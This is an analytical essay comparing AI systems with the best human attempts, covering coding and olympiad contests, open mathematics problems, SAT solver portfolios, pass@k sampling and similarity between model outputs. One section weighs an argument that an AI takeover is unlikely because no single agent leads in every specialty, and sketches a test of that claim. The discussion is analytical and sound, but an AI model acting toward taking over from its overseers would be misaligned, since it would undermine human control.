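AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, holds its World Tour Finals every year. In the heuristic division, competitors write a program for an open-ended problem, and better solutions earn more points. In the algorithm division, the problems have exact answers, and a program either solves the problem or doesn't.

OpenAI entered the 2025 heuristic final with a system that ran by itself for ten hours under the same rules as the human contestants, according to The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals*. The system led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it near the end. GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* gives the final scores as 1,812,272,558,909 points for Dębiak and 1,654,675,725,406 for OpenAI, a margin of about 9.5%. The system finished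 ahead of the other 11 human finalists.

A year later OpenAI won both divisions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reported that the 2026 heuristic final lasted two days and that the organisers chose a problem meant to suit people. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, competitors had to wait at least five minutes between submissions and could not submit overnight. AtCoder based the final ranking on each competitor's last submission, which it ran on new inputs, so tuning a program to the visible tests helped little. Dębiak's rough guess, which he called uncertain, was that people would have needed several more days or longer to catch up. Part of the AI's lead was therefore speed, which matters only when people are short of time.

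The algorithm final followed the next day and lasted seven hours. The point values come from AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm*, and the results come from The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

| Problem | Points | Solved by OpenAI's system | Solved by the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | yes | yes |
| B | 900 | yes | yes |
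| C | 1,500 | yes | no |
| D | 2,500 | yes, after about three hours | yes |
| E | 2,500 | yes, late in the contest | no |
| Total | 8,300 | 8,300 | 4,300 |

None of the 12 people solved C or E, so even a team that pooled all their solutions would have scored only 4,300.

The result was less certain than it looks from the margin. OpenAI's system solved A, B and C within about an hour, but after two hours it had made several failed attempts at D and E. If it had solved neither, it would have finished with 3,300 points, 1,000 behind the best human. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the contest that D and E were much harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen before. He also said that OpenAI's systems from six months earlier could not have solved most of the five problems.

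OpenAI sponsored both years' finals and could choose which contests to enter. It did not compete in the 2025 algorithm final because its models weren't yet good enough, so its record doesn't include a loss there. Two wins is also a short record, since a system with an even chance of winning each contest would win both a quarter of the time. There were two problems that no human solved, which is stronger evidence than the number of wins.

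AtCoder's regular contests have much larger fields. An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI came first in one held between the two finals, ahead of 804 people, using $1,300 of computing. Sakana's paper *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that an earlier version came 21st among more than 1,000 people. That was far above the average competitor but did not beat the best human attempt.

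### Fifty submissions per problem at the informatics olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for secondary-school students, so its best human score is the best among talented teenagers. In 2025 an OpenAI system ranked behind only five of the 330 contestants. In 2026 a system from the chip company NVIDIA scored 535.4 points out of 600. The best human scored 498.27, and a gold medal required 361.12. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that they ran the system during the contest, before the problems became public. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

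Contestants had two five-hour sessions with three problems each. Like them, the system had no internet access and could make up to 50 submissions per problem, at most one a minute. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks of varying difficulty, and the score for each subtask comes back during the contest. The NVIDIA system used this feedback as follows:

1. It wrote up to 200 candidate programs for a problem.
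2. It chose ten that differed from one another and submitted them.
3. It used the subtask scores to write another 200 candidates, keeping what had worked and concentrating on what had not.
4. After four such rounds, it wrote 1,000 candidates, ran them on test inputs that it had generated itself, and submitted the ten that looked best.

So the system could write 1,800 programs for a problem and submit 50. A student also gets 50 submissions but can't write nearly as many programs in five hours. Feedback was also essential. On the 2025 problems, a more general version of the system averaged 344 points after its first ten submissions per problem and 502 after all 50. Gold required 438.3 points.

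Ficek and colleagues used up to 760 GPUs (the processors that run AI models) and say their comparison had equal time and submission limits, but not equal resources. Running all 760 GPUs for two five-hour sessions would use 7,600 GPU-hours, while 330 students spend 3,300 person-hours on the same problems. GPU-hours can't be converted into person-hours, but both sides used far more than the ten hours one student spends.

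After the contest, Ficek and colleagues ran the general version five times on the 2026 problems. Its scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7, so at least one run would have lost to the top student, who scored 498.27. If the scores follow a bell curve, this range suggests a standard deviation of about 22 points and roughly a six in seven chance of beating that student. The version used in the live contest was probably somewhat better, but it ran only once. A different set of problems would also change the best human score, which adds uncertainty that the reruns don't capture.

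*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) later reported a stronger result on the same problems, a score of 600 out of 600, though outside the live contest. Its open-source system solves and reviews olympiad problems over several sessions. The best human could only tie that score, however many took part.

### A perfect score at the mathematics olympiad

Students at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) write proofs for six problems worth seven points each, so a perfect score is 42. An AI that scores 42 wins outright only if no student does the same. A tie at 42 doesn't show which side is better, because both might have been able to solve harder problems. OpenAI also reached the maximum score in the AtCoder algorithm final, but the best human there was 4,000 points behind, and solving times would have broken a tie.

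*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's official entry to the 2026 IMO scored 30 out of 42, one point above the threshold for a gold medal. The official graders gave it full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6.

The system wrote 384 proofs for each problem in its first round and had two of its models judge them. A proof passed only if the models judged it complete and correct all 16 times. If none passed, the system revised the best ones using the judges' criticisms. It settled on all four full-mark proofs within 76 minutes of the start of a session, and on the two proofs that earned one point each within 100 minutes. It made no further improvement in the rest of the four-and-a-half-hour session.

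Near the end of the contest, the system's own judges estimated its total at about 32 points. A separate panel of models graded the proofs afterwards and gave about the same total. Both gave too much credit for problems 3 and 6. Moshkov and colleagues conclude that the models probably miss the same errors. If so, adding more judges of the same kind would not have helped. At the IOI, by contrast, the system could use the official tests to find out which programs worked.

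Other systems later solved all six problems. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) ran five models on them after the contest, through each provider's web interface and through two kinds of agent software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six in both kinds of agent software, while the weaker models failed problem 3 in all 18 of their runs there. A second AI model checked each proof, and three former IMO medallists reviewed the checks. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* also reports solving formal versions of all six problems. Solving all six is a perfect IMO score, but these runs were not entries in the competition.

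### 372 problems out of 4,000

Unsolved mathematical problems have no ceiling of this kind. Every human attempt at them so far has failed, sometimes after decades of work, so any correct solution beats the best of those attempts.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers produced by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model therefore went beyond all earlier human attempts on about 9% of the problems.

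Not all 372 results are complete solutions. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that, by OpenAI's account, the model had fully solved 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. By then, 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14.

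Someone who needs one particular problem on the list solved, and knows nothing else about it, has about a 6% chance of getting a full solution. The chance of getting at least one full solution rises to about 95% if they pick 50 problems at random and would be happy with a solution to any of them. The AI can thus be almost certain to beat the best human attempt on at least one problem and still be unreliable on a problem chosen in advance.

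A list of open problems is also a one-sided test. It leaves out everything that people have already solved, so the AI can win or tie on each problem but cannot lose. On the roughly 3,600 problems where it made no reported progress, both sides have failed so far, and the totals don't show who came closer.

### How hard people had tried

A problem can be called open because generations of specialists have failed to solve it, or because nobody has looked at it carefully. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems of very uneven difficulty, and AI systems began solving some of them in early 2026. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of these supposedly open problems had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's IMO team. Others really were open but minor, and known methods were enough to solve them. In such cases, there may have been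 very few human attempts to compare with the AI's.

Binder (2026) offers a better measure of human effort in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. He ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them, then counted how many of them people or AI systems had resolved.

| Rank of problem | Resolved 1975–2025 | Resolved from May to November 2026 | Share of the group resolved in 2026 |
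|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 20% |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 33% |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 32% |

Before 2026, mathematicians resolved about 1% of the top 300 problems per year. In about six months of 2026, AI systems or people working closely with them resolved almost a third. The problems that had attracted the most papers were resolved about as often as the rest, so human neglect can't explain these successes. Binder also tested whether AI mainly finds counterexamples, which can be easier than proving a general statement. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results from the previous decade.

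Earlier human work still contributed to the AI's results. The most striking October paper concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread. The conjecture is that all the function's nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier work had ruled out only a narrow region. Leech and colleagues note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Failed attempts at a problem may therefore have supplied parts of its solution, as rival teams did for the winning entry in the Netflix Prize.

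On 20 November, about six weeks after that paper appeared, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis, working with the company's internal Claude models. The proportion of open problems that AI can solve is therefore changing fast, and October's 9% describes one model on one list. Alpöge's proof shows what a mathematician and an AI can do together, which is different from what an AI can do alone or what the best of many people can do without AI.

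### What the successes cost

In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI put the average computing used for an October result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total cost per success was about 11 times that, or roughly $1,000 to $11,000. For comparison, Binder's low estimate is that a person would need four to five months of full-time research to solve one of the problems he studied.

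Some problems took far more effort. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, used 10,000 AI agents and cost millions of dollars, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The Riemann result in the October release did not come from the standard procedure either. The 9% success rate therefore mostly reflects a modest effort on each problem, and a larger effort might have solved more.

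### Tasks that come with a score

Success on all these tests is easy to recognise, at least for an expert. AtCoder and the IOI run the submitted programs, and Lean checks proofs. *FrontierMath* describes a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built from problems mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. It includes only problems whose solutions a program can verify. Such checks make the results trustworthy, but they also favour a system that produces thousands of attempts and uses a test to choose among them. Much ordinary work, such as coming up with product ideas or making forecasts, has no such test.

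Failed attempts also had few consequences. An incorrect program at AtCoder's algorithm final added five minutes of penalty time, which counted only in a tie, and nobody was harmed when OpenAI's model made no progress on 3,600 problems. The problems also stayed the same throughout, with no opponent to change them in response to early attempts. A system that eventually succeeds under these conditions may do much worse where the first mistake causes serious damage or warns a rival.

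The problems may also be hard for different reasons than practical work is. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, although he expects some of the ideas to prove useful once mathematicians understand them. Being better than every mathematician at finding a proof is good evidence that an AI can solve hard, well-defined problems, but weaker evidence that it can do tasks such as negotiating or running an organisation, which depend on other people's reactions and where it may take months to learn whether an attempt has worked.

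## Specialisation: the best entrant on each problem

Finding proofs and negotiating call for different abilities, and people can assign a different specialist to each. In a contest that covers several kinds of task, an entrant can win overall and still lose to somebody on every problem:

| Entrant | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 2 | 20 |
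| Chloe | 3 | 4 | 10 | 17 |

Anna is the single best, meaning the entrant with the best overall score. The virtual best is an imaginary entrant who gets the best score anyone achieved on each problem, which here totals 9 + 9 + 10 = 28. It can never do worse than the single best, and it matches the single best only if one entrant comes first or ties for first on every problem.

The gap between 24 and 28 may come from luck or from specialisation. If Ben was just lucky on problem 1, he will have no advantage on a similar problem next time. But if he is a geometer and problem 1 is about geometry, a team could have assigned him the problem in advance. Specialisation therefore makes the best attempt easier to use, because people often know who to ask.

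### Competitions for SAT solvers

Computer scientists have measured this gap most thoroughly in SAT solvers, programs that decide whether any combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true. "A or B, but not both" is satisfiable, for example with A true and B false, while "A and not A" is unsatisfiable. Engineers use solvers to check circuits and software, and their formulas can have millions of variables.

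The SAT Competition has compared solvers since 2002 by running every entrant on the same formulas. Under the 2026 rules, set out in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, a solver in the main track had 5,000 seconds per formula. It scored its running time if it succeeded and 10,000 if it failed, and the lowest average won. A solver that took 100 seconds on one formula, took 2,000 on another and failed on a third would average about 4,033. Because each failure raises the average so much, a solver that can handle many kinds of formula usually beats one that is extremely fast on a few.

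*The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that AE-Kissat-MAB won the main track by solving 327 of 400 formulas. It solved 173 satisfiable formulas, more than its closest rivals, but only 154 unsatisfiable ones, while CaDiCaL-SC2025 solved 161. The virtual best, which takes the best entrant on each formula, therefore solved at least 173 + 161 = 334. In 2024, by contrast, Kissat-sc2024 led in both categories and solved 306 of 400 formulas, according to *The Results of SAT Competition 2024* (Heule, Iser and colleagues, 2024).

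A solver can lead a whole category and still be slower than some rival on most individual formulas. Bach, Iser and Böhm (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of k-Portfolios of Recent SAT Solvers*, counted the formulas on which each solver in the 2020 and 2021 competitions did best. The highest count for any solver was 46 formulas in 2020 and 25 in 2021, out of several hundred.

Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) report in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* that the virtual best would have beaten the winner in every SAT Competition so far. They also ran the winners from 2023 to 2026 on 189 families of formulas, each from one source, such as a particular puzzle or software checker. The newest winner, from 2026, was the best of the four on only 21% of the families. The 2024 winner was the best on 32%, the 2025 winner on 31% and the 2023 winner on 17%.

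One reason is that the solvers' methods do poorly on different kinds of formulas. Most modern solvers search through possible values and record a new rule whenever they reach a contradiction. This can take exponentially long on formulas that require an odd number of certain variables to be true. A standard method for solving systems of linear equations handles those formulas quickly but is useless for most others. *Hard Instances on Demand* (2026) tested solvers with different methods on families of formulas that experts had designed to be hard, and found that each family was easy for at least one solver.

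### Choosing a solver for each formula

Someone with unlimited computers can match the virtual best by running every solver at once and stopping when one finishes. *Is Algorithm Selection Worth It?* treats this as equivalent to the virtual best, provided the solvers don't slow each other down. The French laboratory CRIL built ppfolio, a deliberately simple program that runs different solvers side by side on one machine, and found that this could work well even though the solvers competed for memory. But the 2025 main track had 26 solvers, so running them all would take 26 computers to do what the right solver could do on one.

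A portfolio avoids this cost by predicting which solver will do best. The best-known example is SATzilla, which researchers at the University of British Columbia developed in the 2000s. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developers run every solver in the portfolio on thousands of training formulas and record the times.
2. They measure features of each formula, such as the number of variables and how the variables are connected.
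3. They fit a statistical model that predicts each solver's time from these features.
4. On a new formula, SATzilla first tries a couple of solvers briefly in case the formula is easy. If they fail, it measures the features and runs the solver with the best prediction.

The best portfolio doesn't necessarily contain the best individual solvers. For the 2021 competition, the best pair consisted of the solvers that had finished 10th and 13th, because each did well where the other did badly. Bach and colleagues found that the gains from adding solvers shrank very quickly as portfolios grew. A specialist also helps only if it is used on the right problems, and they found that standard models for predicting which solver to use gave no further improvement beyond very small portfolios.

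Cooperation between solvers can also substitute for diversity. MallobSat, the best parallel solver of 2025, runs many nearly identical solvers that share what they have worked out. Its developers describe it as "not a portfolio solver", according to SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025). In 2026 a newer version with 32 processor cores solved 300 formulas within 1,000 seconds each, while the winner of the main track solved 276 on a single core within 5,000 seconds each, according to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026). With 800 cores and 200 seconds per formula, MallobSat solved 301.

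### Solvers that language models wrote

Language models had begun to improve SAT solvers by 2025. According to Green and colleagues, a language model helped produce *AE-Kissat-MAB*. *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025) split a solver into separate parts so that a model could rewrite the solver's rules of thumb, and the revised solver ran faster than leading solvers on several collections of formulas.

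Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, let AI agents rewrite whole solvers, starting with five from the 2024 competition. In each of 70 cycles, one Claude model planned changes, another edited the code, and automatic tests checked the new solver's correctness and speed. The three best new solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 formulas, compared with 334 for the champion, AE-Kissat-MAB, on the same computers. Yu and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, outside the competition. They also call the champion human-designed, which conflicts with Green and colleagues' account, so the result is not a clean comparison of AI with people.

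AI-generated and AI-tuned solvers could not win the regular prizes in the 2026 competition, but they had separate awards. The published rules did not require the winners of these awards to beat the best of the other solvers. Only the experimental track had such a condition, requiring every solver to "outperform any of the top three solvers" of the main track. So an AI award alone is not evidence that an AI-written solver beat the human-written ones.

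The strongest evidence comes from specialist solvers that Green and colleagues had an AI agent build. For each of the 189 families, the agent saw 80% of the formulas and wrote a solver from scratch, which the researchers tested on the remaining 20%. One solver recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and shows that they require more rooks than the rows can hold. When given a formula from another family, most of the solvers stop immediately without an answer.

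Each specialist took an average of an hour and a half to produce and cost an average of $37. On 121 of the 189 families, the specialist outperformed whichever of the four recent champions had done best on that family's training formulas. Across all the families, the specialists' scores were about five times better on average, including the time needed to check their answers. A solver assembled from more than a hundred specialists won what Green and colleagues call the SAT track of the 2026 competition. This seems to mean the ranking on satisfiable formulas, because another solver, satsuma-iter+kissat, won overall.

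One general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote all of these specialists. An AI may therefore not need to be the best at everything itself if it can quickly build a tool that is. Here GPT-5.6 Sol had plenty of examples to work from, a clear measure of success and an easy way to check every answer, but its specialists still failed to beat the best champion on 68 families.

### Scientists from distant fields

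Knowing which specialist to ask is often harder with people. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 research problems that 26 companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories. The companies posted the problems on InnoCentive, a website with a network of up to 80,000 scientists. More than 12,000 scientists expressed interest, and the companies judged the solutions without knowing who sent them.

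Scientists were more likely to submit a winning solution the further they judged the problem to be from their own field. Women also did significantly better than men. Jeppesen and Lakhani interpret this as another outsider advantage, because women are often outside the scientific establishment, but sex is a very indirect measure of being an outsider.

Their explanation is that outsiders see a problem differently and try other methods. In one case they cite, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve what a company had thought was a chemistry problem. In an older example, the British Parliament offered a prize of up to £20,000 in 1714 for a way to determine longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, who advised the judges, insisted that only astronomy could solve the problem, but the practical solution was a clock by John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker.

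This doesn't mean that a typical biologist is better at chemistry than a typical chemist, because scientists chose which problems to attempt, and someone from a distant field has little reason to enter without a promising idea. The companies' own experts had also already tried and failed, so a standard approach could solve few of the remaining problems. On such problems, an AI that beats the leading specialists in the obvious field may still lose to someone whom no one would have thought to ask.

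### Eight teams on FrontierMath

In 2025, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's o4-mini with both the single best and the virtual best of a group of people. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest between the model and eight teams of four or five, made up of around 40 strong mathematics students and subject experts. The teams had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 questions from FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult problems with answers that a computer can check. The scores below are calculated from Epoch AI's percentages and the number of questions.

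| Entrant | Questions solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | about 4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Best team | 6 | 26% |
| All eight teams combined | 8 | 35% |

o4-mini beat the average team but not the best one, and it solved no question that every team had missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five questions in preliminary tests, so adding it to o4-mini would not have increased the number solved.

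The combined score is partly a result of specialisation, since no team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects. But eight teams also had eight chances at each question, while the model had one. Epoch AI therefore thought a fair human score was between the average and combined figures, at about 20–30%. The extra chances helped much less than independent attempts would have, because the teams mostly solved the same questions. With an independent 19% chance each on every question, the eight teams together would have solved about 81% of them, but they left 15 of the 23 unsolved.

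Models improved quickly after that. By October 2025, they had between them solved 57% of FrontierMath, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Epoch AI had estimated that its human teams combined would have scored about 52% on the full benchmark, though it doubted its method. The 57% is also a virtual best, because it counts a problem as solved if any model ever solved it. In September 2026, Epoch AI announced a harder test of 68 significant problems by Paul Erdős that were still open that August.

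### Whether one AI can be near the best at everything

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses specialisation to argue that an AI takeover is very unlikely. On this view, a single agent could gain control of the world only if it were better than the vast majority of other agents, human and AI. No human is a specialist in every relevant area, and Grilo expects the same to be true of AI systems.

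The strength of this argument depends on how strongly abilities are correlated. Suppose a task needs someone in the top 1% of humanity at each of five abilities. If the abilities were independent, one person in ten billion would qualify, so there might be no such person alive. If each ability followed a bell curve and every pair had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 13,000 would qualify, or roughly 600,000 people worldwide.

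The usual reply is that abilities rise together more strongly in AI than in people. A person who spends ten years learning surgery can't spend those years learning law, but developers can train one model on both. With enough computing power and data, a general model might overtake even the most specialised people. Grilo accepts that this is possible, but he finds it extremely unlikely that one AI would be far ahead of all people and all other AIs, because the other AIs would also be improving and specialising.

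Epoch AI's comparisons from September 2026 give each side some support. On a scale that combines many tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Astra also led in mathematics, with 170, but Fable outscored it in software engineering, 167 to 164. Astra and Fable are strong in both fields, but neither leads in both. Mathematics and software engineering also have many problems that can be checked automatically, unlike leadership or persuasion.

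Another reply is that an AI can acquire many specialists' knowledge by imitating what they write. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) models this mathematically. People tend to write about what they know, so an AI that predicts the typical answer to a question will answer like a hydrologist on water and like an entomologist on insects. It will also answer like an astrologer on astrology, so imitation works badly on subjects where the least accurate people write the most.

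Cunningham distinguishes four standards that an AI might meet, according to how large its errors are:

| Standard | The AI's error is no larger than |
|---|---|
| Weak | the average person's error |
| Medium | the error of everyone's averaged answer |
| Strong | the error of the person who is most accurate overall |
| Super-strong | the error of whoever is most accurate on each question |

"Strong" corresponds to the single best and "super-strong" to the virtual best. An AI that perfectly copied the right specialist on every question would easily meet the strong standard, because no individual is a specialist in everything, but it would only equal the specialists. To beat them, Cunningham argues, it would have to combine different people's knowledge to answer questions that none of them could, notice patterns that people miss, or use knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

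In 2023 Cunningham found little evidence of AI doing this. There is more evidence now. At the 2026 AtCoder algorithm final, OpenAI's system solved two problems that none of the 12 human finalists solved. But those finalists were all programmers, so the result doesn't show that an AI can beat the best person in each of several unrelated fields. Current systems are not limited by imitation, because they also learn by practising on tasks with automatic scoring.

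A better test would give one AI tasks from perhaps 20 unrelated fields, including some, such as negotiation, where success depends on other people. It would compare the AI with the best specialists in each field, then repeat the comparison with new tasks to separate skill from luck. If the AI stayed at or near the top in every field, that would refute the claim that no agent can be near the best at everything. Testing Grilo's position would also require including the leading AIs from other developers. If a different AI won in each field, that would support his position even if every human specialist lost.

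## When the AI makes many attempts too

In most of the calculations so far, the AI made one attempt and people made many. But an AI system can attempt the same problem thousands of times, as NVIDIA's did at the informatics olympiad. The comparison is then between the best of M AI attempts and the best of N human attempts.

### The best of M against the best of N

If luck follows a Gumbel distribution, one attempt by the AI is worth A = e^(a/b) ordinary attempts, where a is the AI's advantage and b is the scale of the luck. M independent attempts are therefore worth M × A ordinary ones, and the AI produces the best attempt with probability

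MA/(MA + N)

Making M attempts has the same effect as adding b ln M to the AI's advantage. A thousand attempts add 6.9b, or about 5.4 SDs. The table shows the effect against a million human attempts.

| AI's advantage, in SDs | Chance of winning with one attempt | Chance of winning with 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.005% | 4.5% |
| 5.4 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 9.0 | 9% | 99% |

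If an AI is no better than the average person and makes 1,000 of about a million attempts, it has only a 0.1% chance of producing the best one, because every attempt is equally likely to be the best. Making many attempts helps much more when the AI is already much better than the average person.

If scores follow a bell curve, the lead the AI needs for an even chance of beating the best of a million people falls from 4.9 SDs with one attempt to 1.6 with 1,000. For a 99% chance, it falls from about 7.3 SDs to 2.6. The second drop is larger because repetition also protects the AI from bad runs. The best of 1,000 attempts varies only about a third as much as a single attempt.

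All this assumes that the AI's attempts are independent and that somebody can tell which one is best.

### Pass@k and the hardest problems

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the usual measure of repeated attempts is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is right. A sample is one answer from a model that chooses its words partly at random, so another run can give a different answer. If each sample has a chance p of being right, then

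pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1%, pass@k is 63% for 100 samples and 99% for about 460.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct sample. This share is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If two samples out of ten are correct, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no correct sample, so pass@3 is 53%. Coverage is the average of pass@k over a set of problems.

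In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) showed how far coverage could rise by drawing up to 10,000 samples per problem from models that were small even then. Google's Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competition programming problems with one sample and 7.1% with 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system limited to one attempt fixed 43% at the time, so many attempts by a weaker model could beat one attempt by a stronger model. But none of the eight models in the older Pythia family solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

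Coverage also rose more slowly than one might expect from the formula for a single problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, solved about 27% of a set of competition mathematics problems with one sample. If its chance had been 27% on every problem, 15 samples would have given 99% coverage, but 100 samples gave only 82.9%, and 10,000 gave 98.4%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference. On each problem, the failure rate falls exponentially, as the formula predicts. But the model soon solves the easy problems, and the remaining failures come from a few problems on which it almost never succeeds. If the model's chances of success on the problems are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k samples is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine samples, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. If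 the model instead had a 50% chance on every problem, ten samples would cut the failure rate to 0.1%.

More generally, they proved that the average failure rate after k attempts falls like k^(−α) if the density of problems with success chance p behaves like p^(α−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. So how much a large M helps depends on how many problems are extremely hard.

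That number is difficult to measure. A problem that a model has failed 100 times might have a one in 1,000 chance of success, or none at all. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) improved forecasts by using a better statistical model and sampling difficult problems more. But *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n samples per problem generally aren't enough to determine coverage at more than n samples, even with an unlimited number of problems. Any forecast beyond n samples depends on an assumption about the hardest problems.

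Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, published in October 2025, reports a test of ten mathematics problems that OpenAI's GPT-5 had failed in 32 runs. Given 100 more runs on each problem, the model solved none of them. If all ten had the same chance of success, that chance was probably below 0.3% per run. Newer models have since gone far beyond GPT-5, so the result only shows what more attempts could do for that one model.

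### Picking the right answer out of the pile

Coverage counts a problem as solved if a right answer appears anywhere among the samples. A proof checker or a program's tests can identify that answer. Without such a check, the usual methods are to take the most common answer or to have another model score the answers, and both fall far short of coverage. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples on the mathematics problems, the success rate of the best of these methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

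Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* why voting stops improving. With enough samples, the vote settles on whichever answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and a particular wrong answer 35% of the time. A thousand samples will contain about 200 right answers, but the wrong one will almost certainly win the vote. With only three samples, the right answer would sometimes win. Extra samples therefore make the final answer worse on this problem, even though they bring coverage, the chance that at least one sample is right, close to 100%.

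They measured the gap by sampling a very small Llama model 256 times on each of 500 mathematics problems. Voting between different models can have the same problem, as *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found with 15 models on a legal test.

| Test | Answers per question | At least one right | Chosen answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Brown and colleagues | 10,000 from one model | 98.4% | 41.4% |
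| Competition mathematics, Bay and Yearick | 256 from one model | 88% | 45% |
| Colombian law | one from each of 15 models | 98.4% | 84.3% |

On the legal test, the best single model scored 90.5%, so voting was worse than using that model alone. *ScaleDiag* (2026) found a similar gap on a different task, locating the right place to click on a computer screen. Taking eight samples instead of one raised coverage by 5 to 11 percentage points, but choosing the most central of the eight locations changed accuracy by between −1.4 and +0.3 percentage points.

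People also need a reliable way to check which of their attempts is best. Without one, an AI with a higher average might win easily, even if the best human attempt was better than anything the AI produced. A reliable check helps both sides, but it is more useful to the side whose attempts vary more.

### Measured similarity between AI outputs

A language model's attempts often vary less than people's. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor, and collected 50 responses to each from every model. They converted each response into numbers representing its meaning and used these to calculate how similar the responses were, with 1 for the same meaning. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarities ranged from 0.71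 to 0.82, and two models from the same company, Alibaba, produced the same motto word for word.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar people's answers would be. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, pointed out that the study didn't include human answers for comparison, and that answers to the same request resemble each other even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of pairs with different ideas had similarity scores above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored that high two to three times as often, so the shared request explained only part of their similarity. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time compared it to a river. The rest included dozens of rarer comparisons, and changing the prompt reliably made the responses more varied.

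A month later, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) added a human comparison. The study took 390 requests, in 13 languages, that had each already been answered by about three people, and collected 50 responses to each request from 23 models with downloadable weights.

| Two answers to the same request from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| the same model | 0.857 |
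| different models | 0.750 |
| different people | 0.657 |

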